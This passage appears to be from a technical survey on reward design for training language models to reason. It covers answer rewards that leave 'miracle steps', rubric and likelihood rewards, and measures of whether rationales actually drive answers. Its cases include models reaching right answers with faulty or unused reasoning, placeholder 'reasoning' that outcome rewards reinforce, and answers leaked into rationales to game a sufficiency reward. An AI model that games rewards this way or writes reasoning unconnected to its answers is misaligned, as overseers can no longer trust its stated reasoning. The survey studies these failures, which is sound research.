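Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied the errors that an answer reward leaves behind. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, to get right answers, then collected four responses to each of 170 mathematics questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed categories for right answers with faulty reasoning, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked and revised them. They arrived at six:

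| Kind of error | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the conditions for an operation | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
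| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these errors are much more serious than others. Many students would forget to rule out x = 0, and a teacher might take off one mark. A miracle step is more serious because the written reasoning did not produce the answer at all. Some coincidences come from the format of the question. Competition problems often ask for m + n when the real answer is a fraction m/n, so a wrong probability of 9/20 and the correct 7/22 both give 29.

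To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of questions with miracle steps and 63% of questions with other kinds of error. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

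Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely cause, since the model did poorly on these problems even with reasoning and its candidate answers were specific to each one. They also say the evidence is only correlational. The comparison covers few miracle steps, and a model can narrow down the plausible answers without having seen the problem before. In either case the answer is partly available before the reasoning starts, which is when β can exceed α. The written steps may then contribute nothing to the answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the steps contribute.

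Larger models made the same kinds of error. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They gave each question once to four leading models of 2025, and human annotators checked the responses. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions, because the selection favoured problems on which bad reasoning can produce the right answer. The annotators found o4-mini's explanations hard to assess because they were so short.

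Newer models still have this problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) estimates that, on very hard science and mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used invalid shortcuts in about 37% of cases in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry. The estimates are based on an automatic judge's verdicts, corrected using 300 expert-labelled solutions. The correction raised all three figures.

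A rationale can contain errors that do not affect its final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps in a rationale depend on which others, and found that about 89% of the erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. Models often try an approach, abandon it and start again. A standard that rejects a rationale for any error would reject many whose argument is valid, so estimates of how often correct answers rest on unsound reasoning depend heavily on how annotators treat abandoned work. Mang and colleagues told their automatic judge not to count errors that the model later corrected.

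### Replacing the answer reward with a rubric

Mang and colleagues then tried to reduce these errors by changing the reward. Their method, the Rubric Reward Model, has three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. It has to accept any valid method and give points for specific actions, such as checking a condition or linking one step to the next.
2. Gemini uses the scheme to score a range of responses from 0 to 10.
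3. A copy of Qwen3-4B-Base learns to predict those scores from the problem, the scheme and the response. It first imitates Gemini's analyses and scores, then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10.

The resulting model reads a response, writes an analysis and gives a score, which replaces the 0/1 answer reward in the policy's training.

For "Simplify 16/64", a scheme might give four points for finding a common factor, two for each correct division and two for the right final fraction. A would score 10, C would score 6, and B and D would score 2 each. Under GRPO, the advantages would be +1.51 for A, +0.30 for C and −0.90 for B and D. The opening shared by A and C now gets credit from both. However, C also becomes more likely even though its answer is wrong, while B and D, which have the right answer, become less likely.

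All of this depends on the reward model applying the scheme properly. When tested on identifying right answers with faulty reasoning, it had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the faulty cases and raises few false alarms. An existing reward model for reasoning steps scored 0.38, and a 4-billion-parameter model given a description of the six errors scored 0.55. Of the responses that the new reward model gave full marks, 17.6% still had faulty reasoning.

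Mang and colleagues trained two policies from Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other using rubrics, with otherwise identical settings. They measured Verified Pass@1024, which works like CoT-Pass@K but with Gemini as the judge. On AIME 2024, the answer-reward policy scored 26.7% and the rubric-reward policy scored 62.6%. Ordinary Pass@1024 was also higher with the rubric reward, at 83.9% compared with 57.9%, so the rubric reward helped the policy find right answers as well as justify them.

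The mix of errors also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, ignored conditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute that increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more chances for small mistakes.

These counts probably overstate the improvement, because they leave out responses to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score and so miss any faulty rationale that the rubric failed to catch. Human labels on a smaller set of responses show a weaker effect. Of the 403 right answers from the policy trained on answers, 152 (38%) had faulty reasoning, compared with 153 of 457 (33%) for the policy trained with rubrics. The number of right answers with sound reasoning rose from 251 to 304, while the number with faulty reasoning barely changed.

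The cause of the improvement is uncertain because Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the reward model and judged the final results. The rubric policy thus received guidance derived from a much stronger model on every training problem, while the other policy received one bit per response. A fairer comparison would have Gemini score the responses without rubrics, but Mang and colleagues considered that too expensive. They found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric policy, although the annotators found sound reasoning in about a quarter of the right answers that Gemini flagged as faulty.

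The study shows that many unsound rationales remain after training. The annotators' 38% is fairly close to the roughly 30% that Wen and colleagues' judge rejected, though the models and standards differed. This does not refute Wen and colleagues' theorem, because the study did not measure how often the base model reasoned soundly before training and so can't show whether the answer reward raised or lowered that share.

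### Changes inside the model

A policy might write sound rationales more often because it has become better at detecting mistakes, or only because it has become more likely to use methods it could already use. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for signs of better mistake detection in 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved every 200 steps during RLVR. The model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

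Bangera and Gupta inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number or swapping an operation, and let the model continue. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random faulty example above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. For the added 3, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 in all 13 versions, with no trend beyond the measurement error, and the other two kinds of error gave similarly flat results.

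An insensitive method does not seem to explain the flat result. Using the same procedure, Bangera and Gupta trained a probe to distinguish early versions of the model from late ones. It scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer but was close to chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changed how the model chooses its output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

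This is compatible with the theorem, which implies that sound rationales become more common but not that the model understands errors any better. It also fits the view that RLVR mostly reinforces what a model can already do. But the evidence comes from one small model, one type of task and a gain of 3.3 points. A probe can show that information about an error is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The study could also have missed an early change, because the earliest version it tested had already gone through 200 steps of RLVR. Wen and colleagues saw CoT-Pass@K improve within the first 20 steps of their own run.

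## Rewarding a rationale for making the known answer more probable

An answer check gives the same reward to a rationale that makes the right answer almost certain as to one that leaves the model to guess it. A likelihood reward can distinguish the two because it depends on how probable the rationale makes the reference answer. It requires a reference answer but no program to compare answers, so developers can also use it where answers are hard to compare, such as free-text answers in law or medicine, or whole proofs.

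### From a rationale to a number

The policy reads the question x and writes a rationale z. The training program stops it there and inserts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would have gone. It then runs the model once over the question, the rationale and the reference answer, and records the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer. If the answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

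P(z) = π(reference answer | x, z) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each of these probabilities also depends on the earlier tokens of the reference answer. Scoring takes little compute because the model processes the answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token.

Four rewards use these numbers in different ways:

| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | VeriFree |
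| Mean token probability | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | RLPR |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ | JEPO with one rationale |
| Group log-probability | log of the mean of P(z) over a group of rationales | JEPO |

All three methods date from 2025. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. They found that the answer must be inserted carefully, because a tokenizer may merge the last character of the answer tag with whatever follows it. Cutting the text at the visible tag can therefore produce a token sequence that the policy would never write. They end the rationale one character earlier, where there is always a token boundary. Training was unstable when they cut at the tag itself.

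### Why the probability equals an answer check on average

Suppose that only one string counts as a right answer. After writing z, the policy would produce that string with probability P(z), and an exact-match check would then pay 1. Otherwise it would pay 0. The average reward for z is therefore

P(z) × 1 + (1 − P(z)) × 0 = P(z)

VeriFree pays P(z) directly. Averaged over all rationales, the two rewards give the same number, so they define the same training goal.

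They differ in how noisy they are. With an exact-match check, the reward varies because some rationales are better than others, and also because the policy may draw a right or a wrong answer after the same rationale. By the law of total variance,

variance of the exact-match reward = variance of P(z) + average of P(z) × (1 − P(z))

The last term is the variance from sampling the answer, which VeriFree removes. If P(z) is 0.9 for half of the rationales and 0.3 for the other half, the exact-match reward has a variance of 0.24, of which 0.15 comes from sampling the answer and 0.09 from differences between rationales. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance is likewise never higher under VeriFree than under exact match.

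The gradient itself has two parts:

average over z of P(z) × [∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(reference answer | x, z)]

The first part makes a rationale more likely in proportion to its reward. The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answer, weighted less when the rationale makes that answer improbable. As in other methods, subtracting a baseline from the reward in the first part reduces the noise further. VeriFree uses the mean reward of the other rationales for the same question as its baseline, and removing it lowered a small model's accuracy by more than 3 points.

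Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. They trained one set of models with VeriFree and another with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checked whether the policy's answer matched the reference. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, VeriFree scored 46.9%, 63.5% and 67.2% at the three sizes, while the runs with the checking model scored 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9%. VeriFree did about as well without a second model in memory. The comparison is imperfect because the other runs also deducted points for bad formatting and for answers much longer or shorter than the reference.

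During the 8-billion-parameter run, average P(z) and MMLU-Pro accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that P(z) is a good measure of reasoning ability. But any two quantities that both improve over training will correlate, and the correlation doesn't show that P(z) picks out the better of two rationales for the same question.

### The four rationales again

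Suppose that the model assigns the reference answer 1/4 these (invented) probabilities after each of the four rationales for "Simplify 16/64":

| | Rationale | P(z) | Advantage | Advantage with an answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides both numbers by 16 | 0.98 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| B | Cancels the sixes | 0.97 | +0.55 | +0.58 |
| C | Divides by 16, but gets 64 ÷ 16 = 3 | 0.02 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
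| D | States the answer | 0.99 | +0.60 | +0.58 |

The advantages use GRPO's formula. B and D receive no penalty, and D scores higher than A because it states the answer. The policy has no access to the reference answer while it writes, so "The answer is 1/4" earns a high reward only if the policy already tends to get the question right. A confident wrong guess would score near zero.

VeriFree and exact match have the same average reward, so Wen and colleagues' theorem about sound reasoning also applies to VeriFree. Training favours sound rationales if they make the reference answer more probable on average than unsound ones do. As with exact match, this condition can fail when the model recalls the answer. Some methods compute the reward from a different model's success after it reads the rationale.

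A likelihood reward can also penalise a sound rationale for its notation. Suppose the reference answer is 1/4. If the policy writes "16 ÷ 64 = 0.25", it will probably go on to answer 0.25, and the probability of 1/4 may be only 0.3, although algebra software would accept either form. Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers would fix this, but listing them all is usually impractical. As a partial remedy, Zhou and colleagues collected several accepted forms of each answer in a mathematics dataset from another model's responses, and the trained model improved slightly.

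### JEPO and Jensen's inequality

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from the goal of ordinary fine-tuning, to raise the log-probability of the reference answer given the question. When the model writes a rationale first, the probability of the answer is the average of P(z), the answer's probability given rationale z, over the rationales the model might write. The quantity to maximize is therefore the logarithm of an average, and a few samples cannot give an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

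Jensen's inequality supplies a substitute. The graph of the logarithm bends downward, so a straight line between two points on it lies below the curve. This means that the average of some logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average:

log(average of P(z)) ≥ average of log P(z)

The right-hand side is easy to estimate from samples, and increasing it raises a lower bound on the real goal. Tang and colleagues call their method Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization (JEPO).

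The bound can be loose. If two equally likely rationales give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the true probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. Tang and colleagues tighten the bound by sampling a group of rationales and averaging P(z) within the group before taking the logarithm. For groups of two, the expected value in this example rises to −0.95, and it approaches −0.69 as the groups grow.

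This reward is for the whole group, so JEPO credits each rationale with the group's score minus the score the group would have without it. With the four probabilities above, the credits are +0.114 for A, +0.109 for B, −0.281 for C and +0.119 for D, so D again ranks first.

The two sides of Jensen's inequality are equal when every rationale gives the reference answer the same probability. Training can reach this point by making every rationale good, or by making the answer independent of the rationale, for instance if the model memorises the answer. For a given overall probability of the right answer, the one-rationale version of JEPO therefore scores highest when the choice of rationale doesn't affect the answer's probability.

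JEPO's fine-tuning term adds to this problem. VeriFree weights the corresponding term by P(z), but JEPO with one rationale always gives it a weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a rationale that ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the reference answer is 6. JEPO still trains the model to write 6 after it, and so to ignore its own reasoning. On MATH, where answers are short, Tang and colleagues found that JEPO generally worked better when they cut the term's weight to between 0 and 0.01. They suspect that a larger weight encourages the model to memorise answers even when the rationale is poor.

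With that adjustment, JEPO performed about as well on the MATH test set as reinforcement learning with an answer check, and modestly better for a model with 70 billion parameters. It was more useful on Numina, a set of harder problems in which the checking program could not handle at least 40% of the reference answers, such as "x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real x". JEPO could learn from all the problems, including those the answer check could not reward. It improved more slowly when the checking program scored the answers, but did slightly better once a judge model had rechecked the answers that the program rejected. A combination that used the answer check whenever at least one response in the group passed, and JEPO otherwise, did well on both measures.

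### Long answers

Multiplying probabilities works badly for long answers. If a reference answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000014. A better rationale might raise every token to 0.9:

| Reward | Each token at 0.8 | Each token at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.000014 | 0.0052 |
| Log-probability | −11.2 | −5.3 |
| Mean token probability | 0.8 | 0.9 |

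The second rationale is clearly better, but the probability reward differs by only half a percentage point. The logarithm keeps the difference visible, but it also gives long answers larger rewards and penalties than short ones. RLPR avoids both problems by averaging the token probabilities. NOVER, another method from 2025, corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the nth root of their product. It uses the inverse of this mean, called perplexity, so a lower value is better. In the example, perplexity falls from 1.25 to 1.11.

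Averaging the token probabilities can give a rationale a high reward even when it makes the correct answer unlikely. Rationale C leads the model to write 1/3, which begins like the reference answer 1/4. The model may give the "1" and the slash probabilities of 0.99 each and the "4" only 0.02. The product is 0.02, as in the table of the four rationales, but the mean is 0.67. Most of C's reward then comes from the "1" and the slash, which the right and wrong answers share. A group baseline removes some of this unearned credit, since the other rationales get it too, but in a fifty-word answer, one decisive wrong word would barely change the mean.

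### Rewards that allow other wordings

All of these rewards favour one particular wording. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that policies trained in this way overfit to the reference text and produce less varied answers, which is a particular drawback in tasks such as writing. Their method keeps RLPR's reward and adds a bonus. Let r(ref) be the mean token probability of the reference answer after the rationale, and r(own) that of the answer the policy actually wrote. The difference between them is

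Δ = r(ref) − r(own), or 0 if this is negative

and the reward is

α × r(ref) + β × Δ, where the second term counts only if Δ ≤ r(ref) / γ

The constants α and β add up to 1, and γ controls how far an answer's mean probability can fall below r(ref) and still earn the policy a bonus. If r(ref) is 0.8 and γ is 4, the bonus applies to mean probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8. The idea is that a policy that could easily have written the reference answer has probably expressed the same thing in other words. But the formula doesn't compare meanings, so a wrong answer can earn the bonus too. If the reference answer is 1/4 and a rationale leaves the model undecided between 1/4 and 1/3, both answers get similar probabilities, and the policy can earn the bonus for writing 1/3.

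For Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3% on six reasoning benchmarks and RLPR averaged 50.0%. Nearly all of the difference comes from AIME 2024, where DARL scored 23.3% and RLPR 16.3%. On the other five, DARL averaged 56.9% and RLPR 56.7%. For a Llama model, the two methods were nearly equal. DARL's gains were larger on other kinds of task, at about 12 points on both logic puzzles and programming and 3 points on writing.

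Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, deal with wording differently. Their reward depends on whether the rationales that lead to the policy's answer would also lead to the reference answer. For a sampled answer a and a group of rationales z₁, z₂ and so on, it is

Σ π(a | x, zⱼ) × P(zⱼ) / Σ π(a | x, zⱼ)

The conditional expectation reward is an average of P(z) in which each rationale is weighted by how probable it makes the answer a. Asked whether quantum physics is deterministic, a policy gave 16 answers in ten different wordings, such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic." The reference answer was "No", so exact match would reward only that wording, but the conditional expectation reward was positive for all 16.

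On average this reward also equals the exact-match reward, but it can still reward wrong answers. One training question asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The reward was 0.752 for the right answer, 14, 0.313 for 13, and 0.00004 for 94. Xiao and colleagues describe such values as partial credit for being close. The answer 13 is still wrong, though a miscount by one may well deserve some credit in a classroom. The formula would give a more serious error less reward only if a different rationale led to it.

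The formula no longer rewards the rationales individually when it is applied to the four fractions. Suppose the probability of 1/3 is 0.97 after C and 0.01 after each of the others. The reward is then 0.97 for the answer 1/4 and 0.05 for 1/3. A, B and D all end in 1/4, so they get the same reward, as they would from an answer check.

Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on general questions and separately on mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the same six benchmarks.

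| Reward | General, 4B | General, 8B | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Rule-based check | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Checking model | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| Conditional expectation | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The new reward did best on general questions and about as well as the rule-based check on mathematics. It was the slowest, taking 67 hours for the smaller model on general questions, compared with 55 for the rule-based check. Computing the reward from 4 rationales instead of 16 cut the time to 56 hours and still gave 48.0%.

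VeriFree did much better than exact match on mathematics and slightly worse on general questions. The two methods give any given policy the same average reward, but that doesn't guarantee that two training runs of limited length, with different amounts of noise, will reach the same performance. VeriFree did worse than the checking model throughout, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues found.

### Meta's comparison

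In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested these rewards under the same conditions. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two sets with long ones. For the short answers, their main results come from runs with 32 rationales per question. The outcome reward was an exact-match check with a small bonus for correct formatting.

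These are the results for the Llama model on MATH:

| Training | Accuracy, most probable tokens (%) | Accuracy, random sampling (%) | Perplexity of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Outcome reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers without rationales | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

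Under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, all four rewards gave similar accuracy. The likelihood rewards were slightly ahead, but not in every setting. With the Qwen model on the other mathematics set, for example, log-probability reached 37.9% and the outcome reward 38.3%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the group version of JEPO only with four rationales per question, and found no strong difference between it and the plain log-probability reward under greedy decoding.

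With random sampling, log-probability training fell almost 7 points behind because its reward penalizes very low probabilities on the right answer much more heavily. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability reward drops by less than 0.01, but the log-probability drops by 4.6. A model trained on log-probability therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. If it gives the right answer 60% and spreads the rest, greedy decoding gets the question right every time, but random sampling does so only 60% of the time. Spreading probability this way also explains the low perplexity. The model is less often confidently wrong, so its probabilities are more informative, but random sampling produces more errors, so which model is better depends on the use.

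On long answers the rewards diverged much more. One of the datasets consisted of about 50,000 mathematical proofs, and the Llama model sampled four rationales for each problem:

| Training | Average length of rationale (tokens) | Perplexity of the reference proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 474 | 3.62 |
| Probability | 470 | 3.62 |
| Mean token probability | 9 | 3.05 |
| Log-probability | 9 | 3.04 |
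| JEPO | 34 | 3.04 |
| Fine-tuning on proofs without rationales | 5 | 3.04 |

The probability reward taught the model nothing because every rationale earned practically zero. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 1 in 10¹¹². The log-probability reward made the reference proofs more likely, but it nearly eliminated the rationale. Training then amounted to ordinary fine-tuning on the proofs and reached the same perplexity. The Qwen model's rationales shrank in the same way, from 226 tokens to 5. These lengths include formatting tokens, so a 5-token rationale is empty. Both models' rationales also shrank this way on a set of general instructions with long answers.

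### Why the rationales disappeared

Kwiatkowski and colleagues do not fully explain the shrinking, but they traced how it starts. They sampled 1,000 rationales from the untrained model for each of 100 problems. Among rationales for the same problem, longer ones tended to make the reference answer less probable. Training compares rationales for the same problem, so it favours short ones from the first steps. (The correlation between length and the answer's probability was slightly positive when pooled across all the proof problems, which would have hidden the effect.) The untrained model also predicted the reference proof better with no rationale than after one of its own.

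The rationales also shortened at first on short-answer mathematics, but there they recovered. One possible reason is that a useful long rationale takes longer to learn, because training has to trace the reward to particular tokens among hundreds. But this doesn't explain why the probability reward caused no such dip. Another is that a long answer, unlike one of a few tokens, gives the model room to reason internally while it writes. The way the reward is computed may also contribute, because the model predicts the tenth line of a reference proof after reading the first nine, which probably reveal the method better than its own rationale could.

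Answer length cannot be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen3 base model with JEPO on their general questions, whose answers were all shorter than seven tokens, and the rationales still shrank to almost nothing. The model ended up worse than before training. Zhou and colleagues suspect errors in the data and JEPO's fine-tuning term, which trains the model on the reference answer however poor the rationale is. JEPO worked on a cleaner mathematics dataset, scoring 83.0% on MATH-500, compared with 83.8% for an answer check and 84.6% for VeriFree.

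Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies on long answers:

- A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the rationales longer, but made the reference answers less probable.
- A penalty for each token below a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens, had the same two effects.
- They first fine-tuned the model to predict proofs that followed its own rationales, so that it got used to having a rationale there. Reinforcement learning then left rationales of 100 to 200 tokens, but predicted the proofs no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

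Tang and colleagues had a better result with JEPO on proofs from the same source. After the same number of passes through the data, their Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, predicted unseen proofs better than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and they were still ahead at the end of training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the training settings explain the difference. Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long, with 64 or 128 problems per update instead of 8 and a learning rate 25 times lower. Their models were also much larger, and a 70-billion-parameter model may write useful rationales from the start. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

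That result, too, depended heavily on the fine-tuning term. Tang and colleagues gave the term a weight of about 1 on proofs. When they removed it from the 70-billion-parameter run, leaving only the reward for rationales, the model improved more slowly and levelled off at a worse likelihood. They suggest that a rationale for a proof is usually a rough outline, and that the model still has to learn to turn the outline into a proof. They measured only how well the models predicted the reference proofs. A model can get better at this by learning the proofs' style, so the gain doesn't establish that the models could write more valid proofs of their own.

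## Rewarding a rationale that the answer depends on and a reader can follow

In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments with proofs, the rationales shrank to a few tokens, so the model clearly wasn't using them. A model can also ignore a full page of its own reasoning. Answer checks and likelihood rewards can't detect this, because they depend only on how well the model answers after the rationale. Other rewards measure whether the answer depends on the rationale, or whether a second model can work out the answer from it.

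### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford University define a measure of each property. A rationale is causally important if cutting it short changes the model's answer. It is sufficient if a reader can recover the answer from it without seeing the question.

To measure causal importance, they keep only the first k tokens of a rationale, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. With all T tokens in place, that probability is p_T. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between the two:

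CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two probabilities p and q it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

JS(p, q) is 0 when p and q are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1. Suppose a rationale has ten tokens, and the answer has a probability of 0.2 after each of the first five and 0.9 after each of the last five. JS(0.2, 0.9) is 0.40, so the CIR is 0.20. If the probability stays at 0.97 throughout, the CIR is 0.

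For sufficiency of reasoning (SR), a program first deletes the answer wherever it appears word for word in the rationale. GPT-4o-mini then reads what is left twice, once with the question and once without, under instructions to follow the written steps and add nothing of its own. SR is 1 if it gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. (Read literally, this also gives 1 if it finds no answer either time, but the near-zero scores that empty rationales received suggest that such cases rarely counted.)

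A rationale can have one property without the other. Suppose a model has memorized that 16/64 = 1/4 and writes rationale A. Cutting A short doesn't change the model's answer, so A has almost no causal importance, but it is sufficient because a reader can get 1/4 from "16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4". A weaker model might get the fraction right only after writing "Divide both by 16". This text is causally important but not sufficient, because a reader without the question doesn't know which numbers to divide. Sufficiency is stricter than ordinary clarity, since a reader with the question could easily follow the text.

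Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. In rationale B, the model may rely on cancelling the sixes, and a reader can find "1 over 4". In rationale C, the wrong answer depends on the division slip, and a reader can recover that answer too.

### What outcome rewards do to both measures

Yu and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, using GRPO with an outcome reward and 20,000 examples per task. The tasks, which programs generate and score, include rotating a matrix, solving small Sudokus and decoding simple ciphers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model had practically settled on its answer before it wrote the rationale.

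Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Tasks with low sufficiency before training also tended to have low sufficiency afterwards. On the hardest problems in MATH, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards therefore do not lower the two measures on every task. The falls seem to occur where a model can learn the task without writing out its reasoning.

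Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by training a second set of models to answer directly, with no rationale. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the direct models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the models with rationales. On the other tasks, the models with rationales were more accurate by about 18 points. The rationale was therefore unnecessary on the tasks with low scores, which is good evidence that the two measures capture something real.

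Smaller and larger Qwen models and a Llama model also ended with low scores on many tasks, although sufficiency improved on more tasks for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The Llama model's rationale for the number puzzle futoshiki became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning faithfulness, similarly suggests that outcome rewards can push models toward accurate answers with incoherent "reasoning shells".

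High scores are less informative. Yu and colleagues print a long rationale that the model trained on MATH wrote when asked for the area above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|. The model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and correctly calculates the triangle's area as 4.5. The region is actually a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), which happens to have the same area. A reader could easily recover the right answer from this rationale, which is explicit but describes the wrong shape.

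### Expert examples and direct rewards

One way to raise both measures is to show the model better rationales before reinforcement learning starts. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both had ended near zero and asked o3-mini, a stronger model, to explain its solutions as if to a student. They fine-tuned the small model on the explanations but not on the final answers, and then trained it with the outcome reward as before. The approximate results were:

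| Expert rationales | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert rationales and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Written steps could therefore help on these tasks, but the small model had not discovered useful ones by itself.

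The other way is to reward the properties directly:

R = R(outcome) + α × SR  or  R = R(outcome) + β × CIR

To save computation, the CIR reward uses ten evenly spaced cuts instead of one after every token. Weights of 1 gave the best trade-off. Rewarding either property generally raised both. Final accuracy stayed close to that of the outcome reward alone, including in three further runs with the CIR reward. The additional reward didn't help on tasks the model could almost never solve, because it contains no information about the right answer.

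With α = 1, the four responses to "Simplify 16/64" would get these rewards and GRPO advantages:

| | Rationale | Outcome | SR | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides both numbers by 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | Cancels the sixes | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| C | Divides by 16, but gets 64 ÷ 16 = 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | States the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

D loses its advantage because deleting "1/4" from it leaves nothing to read. The opening that A and C share also does better than under the outcome reward, because its +1 and −1 now cancel out. But B still does as well as A.

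### Leaked answers and restated questions

D scores zero only because the program deletes the answer. If the policy writes "The answer is one quarter" instead, an exact-match deletion misses it, the reader repeats it, and SR is 1. The four totals become 2, 2, 1 and 2, which produce the same advantages as the outcome reward alone. The leakage problem is that a rationale can give a reader the answer without any reasons for it.

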